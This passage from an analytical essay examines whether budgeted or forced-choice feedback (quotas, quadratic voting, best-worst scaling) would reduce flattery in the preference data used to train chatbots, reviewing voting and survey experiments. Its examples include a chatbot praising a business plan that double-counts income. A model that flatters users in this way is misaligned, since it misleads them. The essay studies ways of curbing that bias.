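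Much of the trouble comes from the last meeting, where everyone casts all their saved votes, whether or not the decision matters to them, because those votes will soon be worthless. Having more meetings generally helps, because a larger share of the decisions then come before the last one.

### Quotas on strong opinions

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) gives a more general argument for rationing, in which the limit applies to each kind of report. In its opening example, two people must choose between two options. Each prefers one, either weakly (a value of 1) or strongly (a value of 2). If they disagree, it would be best to side with whoever cares more. But if they are asked how much they care, both will say strongly, since saying so has no downside and may get them their way. The best fair rule that doesn't encourage lying is an ordinary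 vote, with a coin toss to break ties.

Combining two such decisions allows a better rule. Each person must describe one of her preferences as strong and the other as weak. She has no reason to lie about which matters more, because exaggerating the weaker preference would mean understating the stronger one. If she feels equally strongly about both, she has to misreport one, and chooses which at random. Jackson and Sonnenschein calculate in the longer version of their paper (2004) that linking two decisions in this way halves the chance of a wrong choice compared with holding two separate votes.

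The quotas for K decisions match the known frequency of each preference. If people feel strongly half the time, each person must report strong preferences on half of the decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as K grows, people report truthfully on almost all decisions and the outcomes approach those that full honesty would produce. The proof requires an efficient rule for turning reports into decisions, so that no swap of labels can make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

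A quota forces a few false reports, because raters rarely feel strongly about exactly half of their comparisons. The share of false reports falls in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons in a batch. If a rater has an even chance of feeling strongly about each comparison and must mark exactly half as strong, she will have to misreport an average of about 12% of them in a batch of 10, 4% in a batch of 100 and just over 1% in a batch of 1,000. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) later loosened a bound in the journal version of that paper, but confirmed that the share of false reports vanishes as the number of decisions grows.

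The quota also has to match the true frequency. If 80 answers in 100 deserve strong approval and the quota allows 50, the rater must misreport 30% of the batch, and a larger batch won't help. In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) use a mandatory grading curve as an example. They work out how sensitive a quota is to a wrong estimate of the frequencies, and give a guarantee on its errors for a limited number of decisions. No rule without payments can offer a better guarantee.

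A developer could apply this idea to raters fairly directly by limiting how many preferences they can call strong in each batch. Anthropic's early eight-point scale had no such limit, so raters could call every preference strong.

Jackson and Sonnenschein's theory is meant to control exaggeration by people who are affected by the decision. Raters don't have that motive to exaggerate, because a chatbot's answer to a stranger doesn't affect them and one user's vote among millions hardly changes the next model. They are more likely to be careless than to exaggerate strategically. The theory shows that honesty works best for people who want to influence the result, but not that people with little at stake will take the time to compare answers.

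Kaplow and Kominers (2024) raise a similar objection to quadratic voting. Its core theory mostly assumes that everyone votes and calculates perfectly. But real voters are a selected group, and whatever leads them to vote may also affect how they vote. Users who bother to manage a feedback budget would be a selected group too.

### One answer at a time

These theories assume that people know how much they value each item and roughly what else is coming, and that these values don't change. Most of the theories work best when there are many items and no collusion. A rater who sees a whole batch at once comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a user who sees answers one at a time over several days doesn't.

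A budget changes the mix of votes only if the user holds out for better answers. The user in the earlier example has two tokens and sees ten answers, five of them mildly flattering. If she knows that two useful answers are coming, she saves her tokens for them and gives none to flattery. If the answers arrive in random order and she gives her tokens to the first two that please her, flattery receives 71% of them on average, the same share as under unlimited likes. The same happens if she forgets about her tokens until the end and gives them to the last two answers she liked. In both cases the developer gets two votes instead of seven, with no reduction in flattery's average share.

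How good an answer must be before she should like it depends on how many more are coming. Suppose she has one like left and each answer is worth between 0 and 10 to her, with every value equally likely. On the last answer, her threshold is zero. If one more answer is coming, waiting is worth 5 on average, so she should like the current answer only if it is worth more than 5. With two more to come, the threshold is 6.25, because she can be choosy about the first and still fall back on the second. With ten more to come, it is about 8.6.

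She would therefore withhold a like from a compliment worth 6 to her early in the week but give it one at the end. An early like means she thought the answer excellent, but she may give a late one only because her allowance is about to expire. If a developer counts both equally, the data will again include some of the mild approval that the budget was supposed to remove. Recording how many likes a user had left and how long she had to use them would help the developer tell the two apart.

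If a user misjudges the answers still to come, she may save too many votes and then use them in a rush, or run out early. Once she has run out, the lack of a vote gives no information about an answer's quality. But a reward model that counts every unliked answer as a zero, as Meta's did with hearts, would learn that those answers were bad.

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, criticise budgets with an end date for similar reasons. People who run out early have no way to recover, and the best strategy keeps changing as time passes. They propose karma instead, a kind of token that people bid for a shared resource. The tokens the winner spends go back to the whole group, so tokens keep circulating and the game has no final round. In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025), a person's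 tokens in the next round are her tokens now, minus what she spends, plus her share of what is handed back. Users still have to ration their tokens for future needs, which makes their behaviour hard to predict, according to *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022).

Elokda and colleagues tested karma on 400 online participants in groups of 20. Each participant began with 9 tokens and played 50 rounds. Each round, the software paired participants, told each one privately how much winning would be worth, and gave the resource to the higher bidder. In half of the groups, winning was worth either 1 or 5 points, with equal probability. About 90% of participants did better than they would have if the resource had gone to one of the pair at random, and most of the others had stopped bidding actively. People who strayed from the ideal strategy by an average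 of one token still got close to the maximum benefit.

So untrained people can save tokens for when they matter, at least roughly. But their main mistake was bidding too much when little was at stake, which in a feedback budget would keep mild flattery in the data. The participants also had advantages that a chatbot user lacks. They could see the value of winning on the screen, they knew the odds of future values, and they earned money by choosing well.

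Elokda and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Engelmann and Grimm, whose participants had 20 tokens to spend over 40 periods and achieved nearly all the possible gains. Each period had an even chance of being important, and the experimenters had set the number of tokens to match the expected number of important periods. A developer can't set a feedback budget this way without knowing how many of next week's answers will deserve a vote.

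A chatbot could replenish tokens without using bidding, by adding one a day, much as Casella's committee members receive one vote per meeting. That would remove the weekly deadline. But if the developer caps the balance to stop users hoarding tokens, a user at the cap loses the next token unless she spends one first, so she again gives up nothing by voting.

### Changing moods

The user's felt values may also change while she decides. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, says that the same annotator may give different feedback depending on her mood, the framing and the examples she has just seen, and that her labels may get worse as she tires. Random shifts like these only add noise.

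Impulse is worse, because it skews her judgement in one direction. Suppose that whatever she is looking at feels 50% better than it will seem later. A compliment worth 6 then feels like 9, so she spends her only like on it even with ten answers still to come. The overbidding in the karma experiment looks a little like this, although Elokda and colleagues didn't test for impulsiveness. A budget restrains impulse only if having few votes makes her pause. The theories here don't explain why it would, because they take felt values as given and cover only how to spend the votes.

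The formulas also value each answer separately and add up the results. In practice, the tenth compliment of the week may please a user less than the first, and praise may be more welcome after a string of corrections. If she saw the answers in a batch, she could notice the repetition and vote accordingly, but in a stream she uses a vote on the first compliment before she knows that nine more are coming.

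### How many items and whose votes

The linking result and Casella's results both work better over long series of decisions. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a month would need ten months to reach the 100 items at which forced misreporting falls to 4%. The 4% figure also depends on the items being independent. If a user spends a month on one difficult piece of software, the chatbot's answers may be nearly all good or nearly all bad, and a quota based on an average month will be wrong even if the user asks hundreds of questions.

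More items are also harder to keep in mind. Casella and Sanchez point out that the mathematics requires giving people many credits, but people in experiments routinely struggle when they have many options. They simplified their own version to four kinds of ballot, ranging from one vote on each proposition to a single strong vote on one of them. A feedback budget could easily require more items, for statistical reasons, than anyone will compare.

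Collusion is a particular weakness of quadratic voting, because the first vote on any item takes the fewest credits. Suppose two people with different favourites have 16 credits each. Alone, each would put 4 votes on her own favourite. If each instead puts 2 votes on both favourites, the totals are the same but each person spends only 8 credits. Spending the other 8 in the same way raises each favourite's total to about 5.7 votes. Georgescu and colleagues call collusion the most worrying disadvantage of quadratic voting, with or without a fixed budget. Fake accounts work even better, because 16 credits buy 4 votes for one item from a single account but 16 votes when divided among 16 accounts. Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas are more resistant, because their full rule checks any group's reports for signs of coordination and replaces suspicious ones with random reports.

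This matters a great deal on a social feed, where thousands of people see the same post and its author may badly want votes, but it matters little for a private chatbot, because nobody else sees the answer and users have hardly anything to coordinate on.

Public posts also weaken the assumption that each extra vote does the same amount of good. Casella and Sanchez note that a careful voter with a bonus vote should consider where it might change the result, as well as where she cares most. A user with five likes might skip an excellent post that already has 10,000 likes and support an obscure one instead. Her votes would then reflect how much she values each post multiplied by how much she thinks her vote will help it, and popular posts would look worse than they are. Hiding the vote counts would reduce the problem.

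For private chats, a developer could avoid many of the timing problems by letting users cast their votes at the end of the week, after seeing all of that week's answers. A user could then compare the answers before voting and would have no reason to save votes for later. She would also be voting some time after a compliment had pleased her, and might by then have discovered that the tax advice was wrong. But she would have to look back through a week of answers, which she might not bother to do, since the software developers in Google's logs seldom even pressed a button to rate one.

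## Quadratic voting tested against ordinary survey scales

Researchers have tested quadratic voting mostly in opinion surveys, where the usual alternative is a Likert scale. Respondents rate each item separately, for example from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favour", and can give the strongest answer to every item, just as someone with unlimited likes can like everything. A Likert rating does record more than a like, however. The typical experiment randomly gives some people a Likert survey and others a budget of credits, then checks which group's answers better match their later behaviour, such as giving money to a cause.

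### More moderate answers

In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) surveyed registered American voters from a commercial panel in February 2016. Of those who finished, 1,095 answered on a seven-point Likert scale, 1,048 used quadratic voting, and 1,055 did both, with the Likert survey first. Everyone considered the same ten proposals, including background checks for gun buyers, a near-total ban on abortion and equal pay for women. Those using quadratic voting had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the proposals.

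Likert answers piled up at the ends of the scale on several proposals, while quadratic votes were closer to a bell curve. On equal pay, skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a symmetrical distribution, was −1.43 for the Likert answers and −0.24 for the quadratic votes. The limit on credits explains part of this difference, because three votes on each of ten proposals use 90 credits but four on each would use 160, so nobody can take an extreme position on everything. The bell curve alone doesn't show that the answers are more accurate.

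The budget's effect is clearer among people who took both surveys. One of them gave strong Likert answers on every proposal except sending troops to fight the Islamic State group. With credits to spend, the same person voted on only three: the minimum wage, taxes on the wealthy and equal pay. Among everyone who took both surveys, 13.1% gave the strongest possible Likert answer to at least eight of the ten proposals, while 7.2% cast three or more votes on at least eight under quadratic voting.

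To test whether the extra detail was meaningful, Quarfoot and his co-authors asked people which issues they would like more information about so that they could take action. They counted three or more quadratic votes as a strong opinion, because about as many answers reached that level as reached the ends of the Likert scale. People strongly in favour of a proposal asked for information almost equally often in the two groups, 42.3% of the time in the Likert group and 42.8% in the quadratic group. But within the quadratic group, strong supporters who cast three votes asked less often than the Likert average, and those who cast four or more asked more often. The Likert survey put all strong supporters in one category, just as a developer's log records different kinds of approval as the same thumbs-up.

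People could tick as many boxes as they liked to ask for information, though, without giving anything up. A Likert scale with more points might also have separated the strong supporters. Quarfoot and colleagues reply that earlier research found scales of five to seven points to be the most reliable, but they didn't test a longer one.

### Donations from a lottery prize

A donation is a more demanding test than a request for information because the donor gives something up. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *I can show what I really like*, used donations in two randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. One experiment asked which social causes deserved more government support. The other was a user study in which people judged several aspects of watching video. Participants answered either on a Likert scale or with quadratic votes. They then entered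 a lottery for $35 and said how much of the prize they would donate to each cause, or put towards each aspect of the video, if they won.

When people had enough credits, quadratic votes matched the donations more closely than Likert answers did, an effect the researchers describe as medium to high. According to the Crowd Dynamics Lab, which ran the experiments, medium and large budgets gave a better match than small ones. One likely reason is that a small budget leaves little room to express degrees of preference. With 10 credits and ten items, a person can give every item one vote, or give one item three votes and another one vote, but she has few options in between. With 100 credits, she can vary the number of votes much more from item to item.

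The simplest kind of feedback budget, such as five thumbs-up a week with at most one per answer, is small and doesn't let people show how strongly they approve of an answer. These experiments did not test such a budget, and their results count somewhat against it because they support giving people enough credits to express differences. They offer no evidence that tighter rationing makes feedback more accurate.

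The lab ran a third experiment to find out which part of the method mattered. It gave some people a budget with linear costs, so that a fourth vote on an item used no more credits than the first. It gave others quadratic costs but no budget. In preliminary results, neither version matched behaviour significantly better than a Likert scale. The lab concludes that a survey needs both the budget and the quadratic costs.

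The theory in the previous section predicts something similar, since linear costs lead a sincere person to put everything on her favourite item. Without a budget, the quadratic cost doesn't limit her choices, because spending 16 credits on one item takes nothing away from another. But the result doesn't fully support the lab's conclusion. Failing to find a difference from Likert doesn't show that a linear budget does worse than a quadratic one, particularly in a preliminary experiment that may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

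Using donations as the yardstick might favour voting methods with a budget, simply because participants also have a budget when they divide $35 among several causes. The linear result counts against this. The donation task is more like linear voting than quadratic voting, since a dollar given to one cause is a dollar less for another, yet linear voting did no better than Likert.

Of these studies, the video experiment is the closest to product feedback, because people judged something they had just experienced. But they judged aspects of one product rather than choosing between a pleasant answer and a correct one.

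### Opinions that people act on

The most thorough comparison is by Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*. In October 2018 they surveyed 3,551 Americans from a panel designed to represent the adult population. The questions covered ten policies, including gun control, a wall on the Mexican border, paid parental leave, a $15 minimum wage and a cap on federal spending. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three surveys:

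- a Likert scale, on which people chose a side and then said whether they felt that way a great deal, moderately or a little;
- the same scale, followed by a question about how important the issue was to them personally;
- quadratic voting, with 100 credits to spend across the ten policies.

Afterwards, respondents learned that they were in a lottery that would give 40 people $100 each. They could promise some or all of the prize to one of four groups campaigning for or against immigration or gun control, and keep the rest. About 4,000 people were in the draw, so promising the whole $100 meant giving up only about $1 on average. The researchers later found that rules on tax-exempt research money prohibited the donations, so they made none and the winners received the full prize. Respondents did not know this when they chose, so their choices still show what they were willing to give up.

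Four months later, 1,569 of the respondents returned for more tasks. In one, they could write a comment to their senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and the researchers counted the characters. In another, they chose how much of a possible prize to give a stranger, and could raise or lower the amount after learning that the stranger favoured immigration and opposed gun control. Most respondents agreed with the stranger on one issue and disagreed on the other, so rewarding the view they shared also meant rewarding the one they opposed. Only this task directly tested whether people would act on one opinion at the expense of another.

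To compare the surveys, the researchers rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a line for each survey and task:

behaviour = a + b × answer

The slope b is the difference in behaviour between people at the two ends of the scale. A larger slope means the survey more sharply separates people who act from those who don't. Suppose 100 people strongly favour gun control on a Likert scale, but half would donate $40 each and half nothing. They all fall into one category, with an average donation of $20. If the donors cast six quadratic votes and the others cast two, they fall into separate categories, with averages of $40 and $0.

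Likert answers did reasonably well, since people who reported strong opinions behaved differently from people who reported mild ones on every task. But the slope for quadratic voting was significantly steeper on both sets of donations. For donations to the gun-related groups, the two slopes differed by 0.59 standard deviations of the donation. On the four outcomes measured in the later tasks, the quadratic slopes were at least twice the Likert slopes, although the smaller sample made these estimates less precise.

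A steeper slope doesn't necessarily mean that a person's answer predicts her behaviour better. The correlation between answers and behaviour equals the slope times the standard deviation of the answers, divided by the standard deviation of the behaviour. Suppose Likert answers have a standard deviation of 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, and predicted behaviour rises by one standard deviation from one end of the scale to the other. If quadratic votes have half the spread and twice the slope, the correlation is 0.4 in both cases. The researchers acknowledge that noise rose along with the signal, so their ratio stayed fairly stable. They suggest that a budget of 100 credits may have been too tight for some people and too loose for others. A developer who switched to quadratic votes might therefore get labels that distinguish strong approval from weak but are about as noisy relative to the signal as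 before, and would still need many of them.

Cavaillé and colleagues also checked the votes against respondents' circumstances. Nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay on the Likert scale, so the answers revealed little about who stood to gain from it. Under quadratic voting, the proportion of women among respondents rose steadily with the number of votes they cast for it. Similarly, respondents who were more likely to have a child soon cast more votes for parental leave. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on a lottery or a donation.

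### Asking how important an issue is

A simpler way to measure the intensity of people's opinions is to ask how important each issue is to them. In the survey version that added this question, the researchers multiplied the strength of a person's opinion, from 1 to 3, by the issue's importance to them, from 1 to 5. Someone who favoured a policy a great deal and called it extremely important scored 15, while someone who favoured it just as much but called it unimportant scored 3. People could still give every issue the top score, because neither answer used up a budget.

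| | Likert | Likert with importance question | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible scores for each issue | 7 | 23 | 21 |
| Slope on the later tasks, compared with Likert | – | At most 50% larger | At least twice as large |
| Dropout | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| Data lost, including dropout | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| Training | None | None | 90-second video |

The importance question seemed to add some information, but its slopes were not statistically distinguishable from the plain Likert slopes on any of the six outcomes. Quadratic voting separated donors from non-donors better than the importance question did on the gun-control donations, but the researchers could not rule out that the two methods performed equally well on the later tasks. They conclude that an importance question may be enough for less politicised issues, and that quadratic voting is most useful where nearly everyone chooses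 an extreme answer.

The median person took about as long to answer the Likert items and the importance question as to allocate credits, but the importance question required no training video and avoided most of the data loss. That advantage is small for a company with paid raters, because each rater needs to learn the system only once. It would be much larger for a chatbot with millions of users, few of whom would watch a 90-second video to rate an answer.

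An experiment on feedback budgets should therefore include a group that reports how much each preference matters, without a budget. If that group's answers produced equally good training data, a developer would have no reason to ration votes. A developer might also get part of the benefit from information it already collects, such as the strength ratings that Anthropic left out of its early training.

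### When votes decide an outcome

Measuring intensity well is useful only if the extra information improves a decision. Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, studied decisions directly in the California experiment that supplied the previous section's figures on concentrated votes. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians on Mechanical Turk and asked them about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that year's ballot. These concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants to federal authorities, how long teachers must work before getting tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure projects.

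Everyone first voted for or against each proposition, then divided 100 points among the four to show how important each one was. Half the participants then used a form of storable votes, adding one bonus vote to any proposition. The other half used simplified quadratic voting, choosing among four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 and one of weight 2. To give people a reason to vote carefully, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

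Both systems gave the same result as a simple majority on all four propositions. Since four results say little about how a voting rule performs, the researchers drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each half of the participants, keeping each person's opinions and votes together. They compared the outcomes using

share of possible gain = (W − R) / (W* − R)

where W is the total number of importance points held by the winning sides, R is the total expected if a coin toss decided each proposition, and W* is the total if the side with more points always won.

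Averaged over several assumptions about how people use their votes, quadratic voting achieved 98% of the possible gain, against 94% for majority voting in the same sample. The bonus vote achieved 85%, against 71% for majority voting in the other sample. Neither difference was statistically significant. At least one minority won in about 30% of the quadratic voting simulations and 35% of the bonus-vote simulations.

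Some of those minorities should not have won by the researchers' standard. When the simulated voters used their votes exactly as the real participants had, 36% of the quadratic simulations with a minority victory produced a worse total than majority voting, compared with 28% for the bonus vote. Much of the problem with the bonus vote came from the immigration proposition, where opponents cast most of the bonus votes but supporters had assigned it more points. This involved only a few people and may have been chance, but a few badly placed votes can decide a close contest.

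The same could happen in preference data. Suppose 55 raters mildly prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake and 45 strongly prefer the correction. If each rater in the first group casts one vote and each in the second casts two, the correction wins by 90 votes to 55. A budget could overturn the majority's choice in this way, but only if the people who prefer the correction care more and cast more votes for it.

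Casella and Sanchez found that quadratic voting worked better when they added ordinary votes, one for each proposition, because people tended to concentrate their quadratic votes too heavily. A chatbot developer could copy this by leaving thumbs-up votes unlimited and giving users a small number of special votes for outstanding answers. The unlimited votes would still reflect any bias towards flattery, so the developer would have to decide how much weight to give them.

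Nobody in the California experiment used a Likert scale, so it can't show that a budget measures intensity better than free ratings. Its benchmark was also a budget of 100 points, which people had no financial reason to fill in carefully. The comparison between voting rules is informative only if those points reflect what people care about.

A pilot in Brisbane, Australia, tested whether the survey format affected policymakers' decisions. Bassetti, Chen and Dias, in *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, randomly assigned suburbs to a Likert or a quadratic survey, then sent city councillors a summary of one or the other. Councillors' votes tracked residents' opinions to nearly the same extent, with slopes of 0.71 for the Likert summaries and 0.74 for the quadratic ones and no detectable difference between them.

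This is weak evidence against quadratic voting. The council has only 27 members, and they may follow their party's line whatever a survey finds, or not trust the survey. The pilot also tested whether better information changes decisions, not whether the information was better. A reward model has no party line, but it could still fail to use vote strengths, for instance if the training method keeps only which answer won.

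### Effort and leftover credits

Quadratic voting takes more work than a Likert scale. In the panel survey by Quarfoot and colleagues, people who used it spent 132 seconds voting, compared with 102 for the Likert group, and revised their answers about five times instead of once. The researchers see this as a sign of greater thoughtfulness. Some of it probably was, but 3.5 of the five revisions made a vote stronger, and many people were trying to use up all their credits. Adding votes to an item after a two-second pause also counted as a revision, so some revisions came from people who were just using the controls slowly.

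The extra work led few additional people to drop out. In that survey, 65% of those assigned to quadratic voting finished, compared with 68% for Likert. Cavaillé and her co-authors found a clearer difference, with 6% dropping out against 1%, but no sign that party or ideology predicted who left. Respondents in both studies had agreed to take a survey and expected some compensation. Chatbot users have not agreed to this, so their dropout rate could be far higher. Quadratic voters in the 2017 study also rated the experience slightly lower, at 7.9 out of 10 compared with 8.5, and some complained that the budget prevented them from saying how they really felt.

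Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Organize, Then Vote*, studied the mental effort. They asked 41 people in a laboratory to spend credits on either 6 or 24 social causes, and excluded one who had not taken the task seriously. Half of the remaining 40 used an ordinary list, while the others sorted the causes into positive, neutral and negative groups before voting. Everyone then filled in a standard workload questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100.

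With the ordinary list, the average workload score was 43 for 6 causes and 35 for 24 causes, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. When people sorted the causes first, it was 35 for the short list and 42 for the long one. Each group had only ten people, and none of these differences was statistically clear. The interviews suggest that a long list might feel easier because people stopped trying to compare everything. Eleven of the 20 people with the ordinary list described settling for an answer that was good enough, compared with three of the 20 who sorted first. Of all 40 people, 39 found it demanding to work out what they preferred.

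These interviews also show errors that a budget can introduce. One participant said that medical research would automatically have received a lot more if it had been first on the list. Another had spent credits on the first few causes without paying much attention to the budget. If people do this with the whole list in front of them, they will probably do it more when answers arrive one at a time. The sorting step looks worth copying, since a developer could ask raters to read and group a batch of answers before they spend any credits. But the study had no Likert group and didn't check votes against behaviour, so it doesn't show whether sorting makes votes more accurate.

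Quarfoot and colleagues noticed that surprisingly few people cast zero votes on a proposal. They suspected that some respondents, after voting on the issues they cared about, spent their few leftover credits on single votes where they had no opinion. A chatbot user might do the same with her last credits of the week. To prevent this, the researchers suggest allowing fractional votes or letting people save unused credits. A developer could also ignore single votes, but might discard some sincere ones.

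### From policy opinions to flattery

None of these experiments tested clickbait or flattery. The nearest parallel is a survey respondent who overstates her support for a policy to match her party's position. Cavaillé and colleagues give the example of Democrats who say they strongly support abortion rights, some because they care about the issue and others because that is what a strong Democrat is supposed to say. On a Likert scale, both give the same answer. With a budget, the second kind has to take votes away from something she cares about more, so she is likely to cast fewer on abortion. In an earlier working paper, Cavaillé, Chen and Van Der Straeten (2022) gave this pressure to follow party norms as the reason to expect quadratic voting to measure intensity better.

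The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. The researchers didn't identify which respondents were exaggerating their support for their party's positions, so the improvement could have come from asking people to compare issues, whether or not they had been exaggerating. They list as open questions how much the joint comparison and the quadratic rule each contribute, and how the votes would change if the survey included different issues.

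Even if the explanation is right, it fits some kinds of undeserved approval better than others. Like the partisan, a user who gives a thumbs-up out of politeness doesn't much value what she is approving, so she would save a scarce vote for something else. But quadratic voting would accurately record the enthusiasm of a user who loves being told that her business plan is brilliant, because she isn't exaggerating.

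The studies comparing quadratic voting with survey scales check both against actions such as donating to a campaign or writing to a senator. These actions show how much a person cares about an issue, but not whether she would still care after learning more about it. If a developer tested budgeted votes in the same way, for example by checking whether they predicted which answers users would pay for, votes for flattery could pass easily. Testing the votes against considered preferences would require a different method, such as asking users to judge the same answers again after learning which ones were wrong.

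Survey respondents also had advantages that most users lack. They could see the whole list and move votes around until they were satisfied, and many had held their opinions about guns or abortion for years. Raters who receive answers in batches would have the first two advantages but would usually form their opinions on the spot.

Quadratic votes on equal pay and parental leave followed people's personal stakes, but a rater has no stake in whether a stranger gets the right tax advice. Her votes might instead reflect how confident she is that one answer is better, which would be useful to a developer, or how much she enjoyed reading it, which would reward flattery again.

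## Other survey methods that force a trade-off

Several methods simpler than quadratic voting also make people give something up when they favour an item, and researchers have tested some of them more widely.

For example, a user might ask a chatbot to comment on a business plan that counts the same income twice. The chatbot could point out the mistake, call the plan brilliant, give sensible but generic advice, or ramble. A rater finds these four answers worth 8, 6, 5 and 1 out of 10. The table shows how she might judge them under each method.

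| Method | Correction | Praise | Generic advice | Rambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free rating from 1 to 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Constant-sum allocation | 40 points | 30 points | 25 points | 5 points |
| Full ranking | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Best-worst scaling | Best | – | – | Worst |
| Forced choice between two | Chosen | Not chosen | Not shown | Not shown |
| Forced distribution, one top mark in four | Top mark | Lower mark | Lower mark | Lower mark |

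In constant-sum allocation, she divides 100 points among the answers. If she allocates them in proportion to how much she values each answer, they show both the order and the relative strength of her preferences. But the points are equivalent to linear credits, so if she treats them as influence over the next model, her best strategy is to put all 100 on the correction.

A full ranking of the four answers shows which one she prefers in each of the six possible pairs, but not by how much. Her ranking would be the same whether the praise were worth 7.9 or 5.1 to her.

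In best-worst scaling she picks only the best and the worst. Those two choices settle five of the six pairs, because the correction beats the other three answers and the two in the middle both beat the rambling one. They don't show whether she prefers the praise or the generic advice. Researchers therefore show each item in several different sets, and score it by the percentage of times people picked it as best minus the percentage they picked it as worst. If the praise appeared in eight sets and raters picked it as best in three and worst in one, it would score 25. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) used the method on whole tweets and reported that twice as many sets as items are enough for reliable scores.

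Forced-choice questionnaires come from personality testing. A job applicant might have to say whether "friendly", "diligent" or "sociable" describes her best, whereas on an ordinary questionnaire she could strongly agree with all three. The options in a good test look about equally attractive, so she can't simply pick the one that makes the best impression.

A forced distribution limits how many items can receive the top mark. A budget of five thumbs-up a week works similarly, except that the limit is a number per week rather than a share of the answers.

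### Consistent judgements

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, using two methods. In one, workers rated each term from −4 to 4. In the other, they saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. The researchers collected the same total number of judgements for each method, split each set randomly in half, and checked whether the two halves ranked the terms alike.

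The correlation between the halves was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. The gap was much wider for difficult phrases. For positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. Part of the problem was that workers used the rating scale inconsistently. When they rated the same term twice, they gave a different score 37% of the time.

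Best-worst scaling also reached a correlation of 0.95 with 30% as many judgements. But each judgement involves four items, so workers had to read each term 12 times on average in each half of the data, compared with 10 times for the rating scale. They probably still saved effort, because reading a word takes almost no time. Raters labelling chatbot answers for a developer might not save any effort, because they would have to read four long answers before making two choices.

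Agreement between halves measures noise, not bias, so it would not fall if all the raters shared a taste for flattery.

### Faking in personality tests

Personality tests offer more direct evidence on bias, because job applicants have an obvious reason to push their answers in one direction. Psychologists measure faking as the rise in average scores, in standard deviations, when people try to make a good impression.

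Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, combined studies that used matched forced-choice and ordinary versions of personality tests. Faking raised scores by 0.41 standard deviations on the forced-choice tests and by 0.75 on the ordinary ones. On traits that were especially desirable in the setting, the increases were 0.61 and 0.99. Forced choice removed roughly two fifths of the inflation. The two formats predicted outcomes such as job performance about equally well overall, but forced choice did better when people were faking.

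An earlier meta-analysis, *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019), found that forced-choice scores were inflated by only 0.06. However, more than 120,000 of the participants came from a single study, whose supposedly honest group may also have believed that their answers counted, and so may have faked them too. That would make the difference between the groups small whatever the format, so the matched comparison is the better guide.

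Reducing score inflation doesn't guarantee more accurate scores. In *The Fakeability of Personality Measurement with Graded Paired Comparisons*, Schulte, Kaup and colleagues (2024) asked 573 people to complete a personality questionnaire honestly and then again as if applying for a job. Some used a Likert scale, while others chose between pairs of statements and said how strongly they preferred one. Scores rose less in the paired format, but faked scores predicted honest ones no better than on the Likert scale, and under some conditions the relationship was negative. Applicants stay in the right order if they all exaggerate by the same amount, so a smaller exaggeration that changes their order does more harm. A developer testing a feedback budget could be misled in the same way by checking only whether total approval for flattering answers had fallen, and not whether better answers now ranked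 above them.

Schulte and colleagues also found that how much people exaggerated in the paired format almost perfectly tracked the difference in desirability between the two statements. People who wanted to impress picked the statement that looked better. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* likewise found that tests were hardest to fake when the statements in a set were equally desirable.

This matters for flattery because the praise is more pleasant than the correction, and making a rater choose between them does not stop her choosing the praise. A developer could first rewrite the correction in as warm a tone as the praise, which would remove the effect of tone but not the appeal of hearing that the plan is sound. A rater who enjoys praise is also not faking her answers, so forced choice would record her enjoyment just as quadratic voting would.

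### When top marks are free

Ratings can also drift upwards if nothing limits how often raters can give the top mark. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studied a large online labour market where employers rate freelancers from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%.

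More than half of the rise in stars came from employers lowering their standards rather than from freelancers getting better. The researchers found this by training a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the employers' written comments, then applying it to later reviews. The comments had become more positive, but not nearly enough to explain the rise in stars.

For a time the platform also asked employers for private feedback that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see. About 15% said privately that they probably or definitely would not hire the freelancer again, while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Among those who would definitely not rehire, 28% publicly gave four stars or more. Over about ten months, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly. The platform then began showing other employers averages of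 the private scores. Private scores started rising after that, although the tone of the written comments hardly changed.

Filippas and colleagues attribute the drift to the harm a bad rating does to the person who receives it. Some employers feared retaliation and others did not want to hurt a freelancer's prospects. As more people receive five stars, a four-star rating does more harm, so employers become more reluctant to give one and the average rises again.

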